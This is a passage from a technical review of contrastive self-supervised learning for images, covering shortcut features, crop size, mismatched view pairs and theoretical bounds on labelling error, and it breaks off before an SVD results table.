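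Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, confirmed the random-bits result with a more visible shortcut. They put a random patch, different for each image, in the top-left corner, where it covered a ninth of the picture. They compared SimCLR with a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. The figures are linear evaluation accuracies.

| Dataset | Guessing | SimCLR, clean | SimCLR, with patch | Autoencoder, clean | Autoencoder, with patch |
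|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10% | 70.2% | 10.0% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

SimCLR was the better method on clean images, but with the patch present it did no better than chance on any of the three datasets. The clean scores are low partly because its encoder had only three convolutional layers. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from SimCLR's representations, it could reconstruct the patch but not the rest. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's loss dropped almost to zero soon after they introduced a patch, so a low loss was a sign of trouble, as it was for noisy pairs.

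The autoencoder hardly changed because knowing the patch does not help it reconstruct the hidden parts of the photograph. Chen, Luo and Li had similarly found that random bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, which also learns by reconstruction.

### Why training settles on the easy feature

Robinson and colleagues' proof does not explain why training so often finds the encoder that discards the harder feature. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, offer an explanation based on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. They studied a linear model on artificial data in which each example has a class, such as dog or cat, and an irrelevant feature, such as a grass or forest background.

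If the model's output has too few dimensions for all the features, some solutions with the lowest loss still keep the class. But the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most between examples. When Xue and colleagues trained the model by gradient descent, it stopped representing the class once an irrelevant feature varied more than the class did. This may explain why a few random bits do damage before the loss saturates, since they take up output dimensions that could otherwise represent the photograph.

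A larger output should then help, and it did on MNIST with random bits, except with 15 bits. A second theorem covers that case. If there are so many irrelevant features that nearly every example has its own, and the augmentation preserves them better than it preserves the class, the simplest solution discards the class no matter how large the output is. The remedy is then better augmentation.

The theory covers linear models and a simplified contrastive loss. Xue and colleagues present it only as a likely explanation of how real networks behave, because researchers still disagree about which simple solutions gradient descent finds in such problems.

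The matching task also makes colour unusually useful, because colour is a good guide to which of a thousand photographs a crop came from. It is less help in predicting a label such as "car", since cars come in many colours. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested label-trained image networks on images that kept only one of shape, texture or colour. The networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained.

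### Making the shortcut less useful

Robinson and colleagues wanted encoders to learn several features at once instead of exchanging one for another. Their method, implicit feature modification (IFM), subtracts a small number ε from the cosine of the positive pair and adds ε to the cosine of every negative. In the earlier notation, the softmax probability becomes

p = e^((s − ε)/t) / ( e^((s − ε)/t) + e^((s₁ + ε)/t) + … + e^((sₘ + ε)/t) )

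The formula gives the loss in the worst case, where an adversary moves the partner's vector and each negative's vector by a distance ε to raise the loss as much as possible. It pushes the partner directly away from the view u and pulls the negatives directly towards it. That weakens whatever currently separates the partner from the negatives, so the encoder has to find additional differences. IFM averages this loss with the ordinary loss so that the encoder also keeps the differences it already uses. The change takes two lines of code and adds no computational overhead.

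In the earlier example with ten negatives at cosine 0 and a temperature of 0.2, a positive pair at cosine 0.9 had a softmax probability of 0.90 and a pull of 0.50. With ε at 0.1, the modified probability is 0.77 and the pull is 1.16. So a pair that the encoder already matches well, perhaps by colour alone, keeps changing the encoder.

On Trifeature, IFM improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly, without harming digit recognition. Gains on ordinary photographs were also small, with accuracy rising from 80.4% to 81.1% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. These runs used the standard colour distortion, which probably removes the main shortcut already. On chest scans, the features could predict 61.5% of the variation in a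 measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, but predictions of breathlessness barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested IFM independently, with mixed results. IFM raised shape accuracy on Trifeature from 81% to 99%. They also trained on images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph and an MNIST digit in separate channels, which resembles the random-bits design. Accuracy on the photograph was 11% with IFM and 29% with plain SimCLR, compared with 10% for guessing. Average accuracy over all eight of their tasks was 82% with IFM and 83% with SimCLR.

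Their own method applies Robinson and colleagues' second result. They train an encoder, sort its outputs into clusters, and train a second encoder whose negatives all come from the same cluster as the view. If the first encoder grouped images by colour, colour no longer separates the partner from the negatives. On Trifeature, the first encoder mainly learned colour, the second texture, and the third shape. The final representation joins all their outputs, so it keeps the earlier features. On the combined images, accuracy rose to 87% for the photograph and stayed at 99% for the digit. But part of the gain could come from training three encoders and giving the classifier a representation three times as long.

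*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) also changes what the encoder has to tell apart, in a model that matches sounds with text. Regrouping the existing training items without altering them changed whether the model represented a given attribute.

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces InfoNCE with a loss that compares how much the outputs vary between images with how much they vary between views of one image. The paper tests this loss on artificial data with two informative coordinates and 16 coordinates of pure noise. The augmentation changes the noise only a little, so the views share most of it. The class averages are about 19 units apart along the first coordinate, while each noise coordinate varies by only about 2. In a single run, SimCLR's features nevertheless gave 58% accuracy on two classes, against 85% for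 the new loss.

Wu and colleagues then used their method to help diagnose a type of leukaemia from images of blood cells. It classified 75% of the patients correctly, compared with 67% for SimCLR. There were only 24 patients, so the difference is two people.

Most systems rely on augmentation to remove shortcuts, as SimCLR does by distorting colours. *Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that augmentation works partly because it stops one feature from suppressing the others, not only because it teaches the encoder to ignore irrelevant changes. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) similarly notes that when augmentation is weak, low-level image statistics alone can satisfy the training objective.

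However, the engineer has to know the shortcut in advance to design an augmentation that removes it, and models rely on random bits because no standard augmentation changes them. Stronger augmentation also has a drawback, since tighter cropping makes it more likely that two views have no object in common.

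## Two crops of one photograph: how often they differ and what follows

Two small crops of a photograph share less background and lighting than two large ones, so the encoder can rely less on these shortcuts, but crops that are too small may show different objects. In 2020, researchers predicted that crops between these extremes would work best, and their experiments supported this. About 15% of standard crop pairs from ImageNet show two different things, and later experiments found that deliberately adding more such pairs can improve the encoder.

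### How much the views should share

Under Tian and colleagues' InfoMin principle, a good pair of views shares the information that the later task needs and as little else as possible. The encoder loses useful information if the views share less than that, and keeps irrelevant details such as the background if they share more. Accuracy should therefore rise to a peak and then fall as the views share less.

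In "What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?", Tian et al. cut two patches of 64 by 64 pixels from high-resolution photographs and varied the diagonal distance between them from 64 to 384 pixels. They trained an encoder at each distance and ran linear evaluation on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Accuracy on both peaked at 128 pixels. At that distance the patches share no pixels, but in such large photographs they would often still show the same object or surface.

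Accuracy also rose and then fell as the minimum crop size increased. The usual augmentation picks a crop covering a random share of the photograph's area, between a set minimum and 100%. On ImageNet, accuracy was highest with a minimum of 20% and could be more than a percentage point lower with 8%, the usual minimum in supervised learning. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) reports the same rise and fall.

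Accuracy depends on more than how much information the two views share. Tian and colleagues estimated the shared information from the contrastive loss. Because this estimate is imperfect and also depends on the network, they changed only the views within each comparison. In one experiment, they split each photograph into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removed. The two parts shared the most information at a middle level of blur. Increasing the blur from there first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while decreasing the blur only lowered accuracy. Two levels of blur could therefore give the same estimated amount of shared information but different accuracy.

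Tian and colleagues also proved that, when the task is to predict a label, an ideal pair meets two conditions. Each view must contain as much information about the label as the whole photograph does, and once the label is known, one view must give no further information about the other. Two crops of one photograph fail the second condition because they share a camera, the lighting and usually some background. Photographs of two different dogs come much closer to meeting it. If the principle is right, pairing different photographs of one category should work better than cropping, at least for classification.

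### One centred object or a crowded scene

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, asked why cropping works. One crop of a room may show a chair and the other a table, and training then pushes the network to treat chairs and tables alike. They suggested that this rarely matters on ImageNet because most of its photographs show one object near the centre, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing. Such crops resemble partly hidden objects. MoCo-v2, trained on ImageNet, responded more consistently than a network trained with labels when something covered part of an object (84.2 against 80.9 on their scale), but less consistently when the viewpoint changed (85.2 against 89.5).

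To test the effect of crowded scenes, they trained MoCo-v2 on three sets of about the same size: 118,000 scenes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several objects each; 118,000 single objects cut out of those scenes; and a tenth of ImageNet. They tested the features on Pascal VOC, a benchmark of labelled objects, first on whole photographs and then on single objects cut out of them. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images that contain each object above those that do not.

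| Training images | Whole Pascal photographs | Single objects from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Single objects from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

Training on whole scenes gave the best features for whole photographs and the worst for single objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute this to the classifier's use of the surroundings in whole photographs. A network that confuses chairs with tables loses little accuracy if most test photographs contain both. The model trained on single objects may also have done better on them simply because they resembled its training images. To check, Purushwalkam and Gupta tested both models on whole photographs that contained a table or a chair but not both. The model trained on single objects was still ahead, but only by 74.9 to 73.6.

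Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, disputed the conclusion that crowded scenes harm contrastive learning. They trained MoCo-v2 on 118,000 photographs from each of three sources. The photographs averaged 1.7 objects in ImageNet, 7.3 in COCO and 8.4 in OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs.

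In linear evaluation, the best training set depended on the test. ImageNet was better for photographs of single objects, such as pets (68.9% against 62.6% for COCO), and COCO was better for scenes, such as Pascal's (80.9 against 75.8 for ImageNet). This agrees with the table above. The differences almost vanished after fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the labelled task. Object detection on Pascal scored 53.0 after training on ImageNet, 53.0 after COCO and 53.1 after OpenImages.

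They also questioned how often cropping produces faulty pairs. With a minimum crop of 20%, two crops of a photograph nearly always overlap. When they trained on COCO and forced the crops to overlap less, the training loss rose but the fine-tuned results hardly changed. They reasoned that separate parts of one photograph still share its viewpoint, colours and shapes. Adding several small crops, each covering 5% to 14% of the photograph, raised the Pascal classification score from 76.1 to 81.3. Forcing those small crops to lie inside the large one raised it only slightly more, to 82.1.

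Fine-tuning can hide weaknesses in the features, because training with labels can repair them. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning*, measured frozen features on 212,753 OpenImages photographs, each with objects from at least two categories and about 12 objects on average. Four self-supervised methods scored an average of 16.3 points below a network trained with labels. On ImageNet the average gap was 8.5 points. Excluding one weak method reduces the ImageNet gap to 5.9 points and makes the contrast larger. The two datasets use different scores, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

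Mishra and colleagues then varied the minimum crop size for MoCo-v2.

| Minimum crop | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 26.5 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 43.1 |

The curve rises and falls as Tian and colleagues expected and peaks at the same 20%, but the peak is far below the 66.3 of the network trained with labels. Changing the crop size was not enough to make cropping work in crowded scenes.

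When Mishra and colleagues cropped inside boxes that people had drawn around single objects, the score fell to 45.3, which suggests that mismatched objects are not the whole problem. They then paired objects with their surroundings, using an algorithm that needs no labels to propose boxes likely to contain objects. They picked one box at random for the first view, enlarged it by about 10% of the image size for the second, and took a random crop from each. The score rose to 58.6, with a much smaller gain on ImageNet, from 67.5% to 68.0%. The surroundings of an object evidently help in recognising it, at least when the test photographs are also scenes.

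*Contrastive View Design Strategies to Enhance Robustness to Domain Shifts* (2022) warns that random cropping may align objects with their background or with other objects, which can make the features unreliable when an object appears in an unusual place.

### How many ImageNet pairs differ

Aubret and colleagues took a million pairs of random crops, each pair from a single ImageNet training photograph, and estimated how often the two crops show different categories. ImageNet does not mark where each object is in a photograph, so they used a ResNet-50 classifier to label each crop.

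They counted disagreements in two ways. The looser count marks a pair as inconsistent whenever the classifier's top prediction differs between the crops. They treat it as an upper bound because it includes near misses, such as when one crop of a dog is labeled a Siberian husky and another a malamute. The stricter count marks a pair as inconsistent only if each crop's top prediction is missing from the top five for the other. Similar breeds usually appear in each other's top five, so this count excludes most near misses, but it may also exclude some real mismatches, and they treat it as a lower bound. With a standard minimum crop of 8%, about 15% of pairs were inconsistent. In a SimCLR batch of 8,192 photographs, among the largest it used, that would be about 1,200 positive pairs.

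Neither count is a strict bound, because both depend on the classifier. Supervised training normally uses random crops too, and gives each crop its photograph's label. A classifier trained that way learns to predict "hedgehog" for a crop that shows only the grass around a hedgehog. If it was also trained on these photographs, it may predict the photograph's main object even when the crop leaves it out. Both counts would then be too low. The classifier must also assign one of 1,000 categories to a crop of blank wall, which could push the counts up.

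Nearly all of the inconsistent pairs in the 15% figure must overlap, because two crops of one photograph rarely miss each other completely. In a simple model, the photograph and its crops are square, and crop areas are spread evenly between the minimum and the whole photograph. Two crops then miss each other in about one pair in 10,000 with a minimum of 20%, and in about one pair in 100 with a minimum of 8%. Real crops vary in shape, which raises both rates somewhat but does not change the conclusion. Overlapping crops can still show different categories, as when one shows a whole dining table and the other a mug standing on it.

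### Adding mismatched pairs on purpose

Examples from Aubret and colleagues, such as a chair with a glass, a mug with food, and grass with a hedgehog, suggest that many mismatches pair things that often occur together. A network that learns to associate them has learned something true about the world. Aubret and colleagues compared pretrained networks and found that those whose projection heads better reflected which objects occur together also classified ImageNet better. The correlation was 0.78 when the co-occurrence counts came from COCO. A better network might be better at both, so they ran an experiment to test whether the link was causal.

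They randomly assigned the 1,000 ImageNet classes to artificial contexts that did not reflect real scenes, so boats and elephants might share a context while forks and spoons might not. For each positive pair, they drew the second view from a photograph of a different class in the same context with probability p. Otherwise, both views came from the same photograph. They trained SimCLR and DINO from scratch for 100 epochs at several values of p and measured linear accuracy on ImageNet. DINO uses no negatives and trains a student network to match the output of a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the student.

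With 300 contexts, accuracy peaked at p = 0.3, up to 5.52 points above the baseline of p = 0. At that setting, nearly a third of the pairs met the definition of a faulty pair by design, in addition to the mismatches that cropping already produces. Accuracy fell as p rose further, and DINO collapsed at 0.7 and 0.9, so ordinary pairs are still necessary. With p held at 0.3, accuracy improved as the number of contexts grew. With more contexts, each one held fewer classes and the same combinations came up more often.

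Training a network to match elephants with boats makes it better at telling them apart, probably in part because of the projection head. To see what the head learns, Aubret and colleagues cut objects out of their backgrounds, so that each test image showed a single object. They counted how often pairs of categories appear together in scenes and compared the counts with how similar the network's vectors for those categories were. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

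For DINO, the score on the COCO scenes was 0.09 at the encoder's output and 0.33 at the best layer of the head. For BYOL, it was 0.04 and 0.22. The last layer of the head usually did poorly, and choosing the best of several layers favours the head slightly. There were exceptions, including BYOL on a larger set of 1,002 categories, where the encoder did marginally better. But when Aubret and colleagues trained the models with a single linear layer as the head, the COCO score fell from 0.14 to 0.04 for SimCLR and from 0.23 to 0.02 for BYOL.

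The encoder, however, was better than the head at recognizing categories. In a test of matching an image to another from the same category, DINO's encoder was right 92.9% of the time and the last layer of its head 86.0%. For BYOL, the figures were 89.9% and 71.7%. The encoder keeps categories apart, while the head places categories that occur together near one another.

This suggests how mismatched pairs could help. Photographs of elephants and boats do not reliably share a colour or outline, so to give them the same output, the network has to recognise each category and then map both to the same place. If the encoder does the recognising and the head does the mapping, treating elephants and boats as equivalent mostly damages the head, which is discarded. This explanation fits the measurements, but the experiment does not test it directly.

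The size of the gain needs more caution. Aubret and colleagues built the contexts from ImageNet's own labels, and with 300 contexts, each contains only three or four classes. Pairing two photographs therefore narrows both to the same three or four classes out of 1,000, and the evaluation then measures linear accuracy on those same 1,000 classes. Natural scenes reveal much less about class, because a sofa may appear with dogs, cats, lamps or people. Part of the 5.52 points probably comes from this unusually clean grouping. The better results with more contexts could equally be due to cleaner grouping or to repetition.

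### Pairing different photographs of one category

If pairs from different classes can help, pairs from the same class should be safer, and InfoMin predicts they would be close to ideal. Two sets of experiments gave opposite results.

*Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) started from a simple version of DINO trained on ImageNet with two large crops of each photograph. One variant replaced these with four crops, two from each of two photographs of the same ImageNet category. Another used four views made from one crop by altering only colour and similar properties, so all four showed the same region.

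They measured classification with linear evaluation and with a nearest-neighbour test, which gives each image the label of the most similar training images. They also measured semantic correspondence, which tests whether the features can match the parts of two different objects, such as the ears of two cats. For a marked point in one photograph, the test finds the most similar patch in the other. The match counts as correct if its distance from the right place is at most a tenth of the image's longer side. Geometric correspondence tests matching between different views of one object, with a tolerance of five centimetres.

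| Training views | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Linear accuracy | Semantic correspondence | Geometric correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops of one photograph | 72.4% | 72.6% | 31.2 | 72.0 |
| Crops of two photographs of one category | 31.0% | 38.3% | 7.3 | 57.3 |
| One crop, altered four ways | 22.4% | 38.5% | 20.1 | 68.2 |

Using two photographs of one category instead of two crops of one photograph cut the semantic correspondence score from 31.2 to 7.3. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that a shared category cannot replace two displaced crops of the same object. This makes sense for matching parts, because a network can represent two dogs alike by detecting only that each is a dog. Two displaced crops of one dog show the same ear in different positions, so training on them favors representing the ear itself.

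Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025), in *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, found gains from the same kind of pairing. They hand-picked 29,359 pairs of ImageNet photographs, 157 from each of 187 categories, so that both photographs in a pair showed the same kind of object in different settings. The baseline used ordinary pairs, made by augmenting 157 photographs from each of the same categories. With hand-picked pairs instead of ordinary ones, accuracy on STL-10 rose from 81.8% to 85.6% for SimCLR and from 85.5% to 87.0% for VICReg, a method that avoids collapse by keeping the output features varied and uncorrelated. SimCLR's object detection score also rose, from 48.9 to 50.3, and its classification accuracy was still higher with hand-picked pairs when training ran for 800 epochs instead of 200.

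The largest difference appeared when Alkhalefi and colleagues removed every augmentation except cropping. SimCLR then reached 24.3% with ordinary pairs and 64.2% with hand-picked pairs. Photographs of two different trucks may differ in colour, so the model can't rely on colour to match them.

The comparison matched the number of pairs but not the number of photographs. If every pair contains two new photographs, the hand-picked set has twice as many photographs as the baseline. An experiment with smaller training sets helps separate the effect of hand-picked pairs from the effect of extra photographs. With 50 hand-picked pairs per category (at most 100 photographs), SimCLR reached 81.7% on STL-10. With 100 photographs per category and ordinary pairs, it reached 79.0%. Extra photographs may explain some of the gain, but hand-picked pairs still added 2.7 points when the number of photographs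 was about the same.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of metric is at most a partial explanation. Elsewhere in their work, Sunagad and colleagues fixed the size of both crops and found that nearest-neighbour accuracy was best at 40% of the photograph's area, semantic correspondence at 60% and geometric correspondence at 72%. A change in the pairs can improve one measure and worsen another. Alkhalefi and colleagues did not measure correspondence, so their encoders might have lost some ability to match parts while gaining accuracy. But nearest-neighbour accuracy also fell in Sunagad and colleagues' test, from 72.4% to 31.0%. The choice of metric cannot explain that fall, because a network that had learned only categories should still classify well.

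The training method probably explains more. SimCLR's negatives push different photographs apart even when the positive pairs share little. DINO has no negatives, and Aubret and colleagues saw it collapse once 70% of the pairs joined different photographs. Sunagad and colleagues removed the ordinary two-crop pair from a DINO-style method, so it would not be surprising if training partly failed. Training did not collapse completely, because accuracy stayed well above chance.

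The choice of method alone still doesn't explain the results, because Alkhalefi and colleagues also trained DINO with hand-picked pairs and found small gains, from 81.1% to 81.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 64.5% to 65.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.2% to 82.1% on STL-10. However, they fine-tuned the whole network for these tests, and Van Gansbeke and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can even out large differences between frozen features.

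How the researchers chose the pairs may also matter. Alkhalefi and colleagues matched photographs by hand, while Sunagad and colleagues used ImageNet's category labels. Neither method guarantees that a random crop will show the object, but matching by hand may have removed some poor pairs. Pairs from separate photographs depend more on both crops showing the object. If one crop misses the dog, the two may have nothing in common, whereas crops from a single photograph would still share a room and lighting that the network can match.

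Alkhalefi and colleagues also trained on far fewer photographs, tens of thousands compared with the more than a million in ImageNet, all of which Sunagad and colleagues used. Augmentation gives a small dataset little variety, so a second photograph adds a lot. The gain from hand-picked pairs shrank slightly as the dataset grew, from 4.2 points with 50 pairs per category to 3.8 with 157. That decline is too small to predict a loss on the full dataset.

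None of these experiments changed one factor at a time, so it remains uncertain how much each factor matters. A decisive test would train both SimCLR and DINO on all of ImageNet, varying the share of ordinary pairs replaced by random same-category pairs from 0% to 100%, and score every encoder on both classification and correspondence.

Purushwalkam and Gupta's experiments with video suggest that taking the two views from different images does no harm if both show the same object. They trained MoCo-v2 on video frames and compared three ways of making pairs. The baseline took both views from one frame, the second model paired whole frames at least 40 frames apart, and the third also tracked regions from one frame to the other and paired those. Accuracy on ImageNet was 30.3% for the baseline, 29.3% for whole frames and 36.5% for tracked regions. Frames that far apart may show different objects,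 whereas a tracked region usually follows one object as its angle and lighting change.

### When a mismatch is a fault

A mismatched pair of crops can be useful if the combination recurs. Sinks and toilets appear together in many photographs, so the network has many chances to learn the connection. Pairing a dog with a traffic cone that happens to be beside it teaches the network nothing useful about other dogs. A crop of blank wall is even worse, because it contains no object to connect with anything. All three kinds of pair could be among the 15% that Aubret and colleagues counted, since their classifier detects only that the labels differ. The proportion of those mismatches that are useful is unknown.

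Whether a recurring combination is useful depends on the later task. Associating mugs with tables helps an encoder recognise what is in a kitchen, but hinders it in identifying a mug on a white background or in a forest. In Purushwalkam and Gupta's results, the scene-trained model scored about five points higher on whole photographs and about three points lower on single objects. The same pair of crops may therefore be faulty for one use of the encoder and informative for another.

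Even useful mismatched pairs have to stay a minority. In the artificial contexts, accuracy fell once more than about 30% of the pairs joined different classes, even though the combinations recurred as reliably as possible. The network learns from mismatched pairs only if it also learns about single objects from ordinary pairs.

The training loss does not separate these cases early on. A crop of a sink paired with a crop of a toilet looks as badly matched as a dog paired with a blank wall until the network has learned that sinks and toilets go together. Robust losses, which discount every pair with low similarity, would discount both. Theoretical bounds based on the labelling error also count both as errors, because the labelling error measures only whether the label changed.

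## Crops that change the label: what theory predicts and how to avoid them

A random crop can change what a picture shows. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four crops from one photograph of a dog. Someone who saw only the crops would label them dog, ship, fog and blanket.

The labelling error is the probability that a view's true label differs from its photograph's. Making crops larger can reduce this error, but crops of different photographs then look alike less often, and contrastive learning relies partly on those similarities.

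### How overlapping crops form classes

Contrastive training usually places photographs of different cars near each other, although it never treats them as a positive pair and the loss pushes them apart when they are in the same batch. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) analyses this using an augmentation graph, in which every possible view is a point and a line links two views if they can come from the same photograph.

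If a crop of one car's tyre looks just like a crop of another car's tyre, training aligns the tyre with the rest of both cars, which brings the two cars' representations closer together. A chain of such overlaps can connect cars that have no similar crops. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, which gives the tyre example, uses a graph whose points are photographs and links two photographs if they share a view.

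The same paper shows that, without overlap, zero labelling error does not guarantee accurate classification. An encoder could give all views of a photograph the same vector and scatter the vectors of different photographs at random. Every pair would be correctly matched and the contrastive loss would be as low as possible. But a car's vector would be no closer to those of other cars than to those of pens, so with many photographs the classification accuracy would be close to guessing.

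If overlaps connect all the photographs within each class, the paper proves an upper limit:

classification loss ≤ contrastive loss + 2Dε + 4√α + e/√M

The classification loss is that of a simple classifier that compares each vector with the average vector of every class. Both losses are adjusted for their number of candidates. D measures the length of the chains within a class, and ε is the largest distance between the vectors of a positive pair. α is the probability that the two views have different labels, and M is the number of negatives.

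With the 16,382 negatives of SimCLR's largest batch, e/√M is 0.02. Mismatches in 1% of pairs add 0.4 to the limit, and the estimated 15% for standard ImageNet crops would add 1.55. At the temperature of 1 that the theory uses, a perfect encoder and one that does no better than chance differ in classification loss by at most about 1, so at 15% the limit guarantees nothing. The paper assumes that common augmentations rarely change a photograph's class.

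### Labelling error against connectivity

HaoChen and colleagues also derived a limit on the error rate, the share of images that a linear classifier gets wrong. As Chen and colleagues restate it:

error rate ≤ 4α/λ + 8α

Here α is the labelling error of a view relative to its original photograph. The graph's connectivity is measured by λ, the (k + 1)-th smallest eigenvalue of its normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, where k is the length of the encoder's output vector. λ lies between 0 and 2 and is zero if the graph has more than k separate pieces. The limit applies to an encoder that perfectly minimises the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE.

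Smaller crops create more overlap between photographs, which raises λ and lowers the limit. They also change more labels, which raises both α and the limit. An intermediate crop size should therefore be best, which matches the results of the experiments on minimum crop size.

The formula is much less useful for predicting an actual error rate. Since λ is at most 2, the limit on the error rate is at least ten times α, so it is below 100% only if α is below 10%. Chen and colleagues estimated labelling errors far above 10% for CIFAR-10. The accuracies below are for SimCLR with a small network, ResNet-18.

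| Augmentation | Estimated labelling error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping only | 27.9% | 58.6% |
| Cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| The same, with part of the image blanked out | 48.3% | 62.9% |
| Cropping, with blanked-out areas and hidden patches | 42.1% | 50.5% |

For cropping alone, the upper bound on the error rate is at least 279%, while the actual error rate was 41%. The estimates may be too high, because flipping, colour changes and blur rarely turn a dog into something else. Some of the estimates' rise from 27.9% to 37.5% probably comes from views that were just harder to recognise.

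Labelling error alone is also a poor guide to accuracy. Adding flipping, colour changes and blur raised the estimated labelling error and the accuracy by about ten points each. Colour changes remove the colour shortcut, a benefit that α does not measure.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this trade-off in *Do Generated Data Always Help Contrastive Learning?* by changing the amount of training data. Extra images fill gaps in the graph and so raise λ, but they do not change how often an augmentation alters a label. A larger dataset should therefore need weaker augmentation. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 plus images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10, and looked for the best minimum crop size.

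| Training images | Best minimum crop |
|---|---|
| 25,000 real | 2% |
| 50,000 real | 8% |
| 50,000 real and 100,000 generated | 20% |
| 50,000 real and 1 million generated | 30% |

On CIFAR-10, adding a million generated images without adjusting the augmentation lowered accuracy slightly, from 91.56% to 91.38%. Wang and colleagues then gave each real image ten times the weight of a generated one, raised the minimum crop from 8% to 20%, and made the colour changes weaker and less frequent. Accuracy rose to 93.42%, and most of the gain came from the weaker augmentation. The same recipe raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.8% to 69.6%.

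These results fit the theory, but they could also be explained by overfitting, since strong augmentation makes it harder for a network to memorise a small dataset and a larger dataset needs less of that protection. Wang and colleagues could calculate α and λ exactly only for artificial data, which consisted of two overlapping clouds of points that the augmentation shifted at random. In that data, the best shift size did shrink as the number of points grew.

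### A bound that separates faulty pairs

Chen and colleagues derived a bound with separate terms for sound and faulty pairs. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns the gap between the classification loss and the InfoNCE loss (the first minus the second), again using a classifier that compares each vector with the class averages. The gap is at most

√V + √V⁻ + O(1/√M) − log(M/K)

and at least

−√V − √V⁻ − ½V′ − O(1/√M) − log((M + 1)/K)

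The terms are:

- V is the spread of each class in the sound pairs, measured as the squared distance between a view's vector and the average vector of its class.
- V⁻ covers the faulty pairs. It is the squared distance between the partner's vector and the average for the other view's class. If the pair is a dog crop and a ship crop, it measures how far the ship crop lies from the average dog.
- V′ is the spread of the negatives and the sound partners around their own class averages.
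- O(1/√M) is an error that shrinks as the number of negatives, M, grows.
- log(M/K) corrects for the different number of choices, since InfoNCE compares a view with M negatives and the classifier compares it with K classes.

Only faulty pairs contribute to V⁻, so it is zero when the labelling error is zero. V can still be large, because a class can be widely scattered even without faulty pairs.

If a share s of the pairs is faulty, the faulty-pair term √V⁻ is at most 2√s. This is because every vector has length 1 and a class average has length at most 1, so the distance between them is at most 2. The bound is 0.2 when 1% of pairs are faulty and 0.77 when 15% are, which is half of what the augmentation overlap theory allows but still most of the difference between perfect classification and guessing.

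The theorem does not prove that reducing the labelling error improves the encoder. Shrinking V⁻ lowers the upper limit on the classification loss but also raises the lower limit. The actual loss lies between them and could stay the same. Changing the augmentation to reduce the labelling error would also change V and the InfoNCE loss, possibly for the worse.

The limits apply to any encoder, so they do not show which encoder training will find. They bound a loss rather than accuracy, and measuring V and V⁻ requires labels. Aubret and colleagues found that some deliberately mismatched pairs raise accuracy. This does not contradict the theorem, because the loss need not rise when its upper limit does.

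### Crop size in terms of distances

The augmentation graph treats two views as either overlapping or not, although crops of two different photographs are almost never identical. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Wen and Wang, 2025) replaces overlap with two distances between the encoder's vectors. The first is the distance from a view of a photograph to the closest view of another photograph in the same class, and the second is the greatest distance between two views of one photograph. The paper's upper bound on the classification loss rises with both.

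Changing the crop size moves these distances in opposite directions. A small crop of a car may contain only a wheel, and some crop of another car will probably show a similar wheel, so the distance between the two cars is small. But another small crop of the first car may contain only the windscreen, so the greatest distance within that photograph is large. Large crops have the opposite effect on both distances.

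Cui and colleagues tested this by training SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with several crop sizes and amounts of colour change. Smaller crops brought photographs of the same class closer together and moved views of the same photograph further apart, in the raw pixels and in the trained encoder's vectors. The setting with the smallest sum of the two distances gave the highest accuracy.

The full limit is too loose to predict accuracy, because it divides by the probability that none of the negatives shares the view's class. Cui and colleagues use 2,046 negatives per view, so with 100 equally common classes this probability is about one in 850 million, which makes the limit enormous. They note that collision terms from earlier theories could replace this probability. The experiment supports the trade-off between the distances better than it supports the formula.

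### Compressing the images before cropping

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the labelling error by simplifying each image before augmentation. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a grid of numbers, such as one colour channel of a photograph, as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value. Patterns with large weights carry most of the image, and those with small weights mostly carry fine detail. Chen and colleagues kept only the patterns with the largest weights.

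A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide and has at most 32 such patterns per channel, and an STL-10 image has at most 96. The figures below are for SimCLR with ResNet-18.

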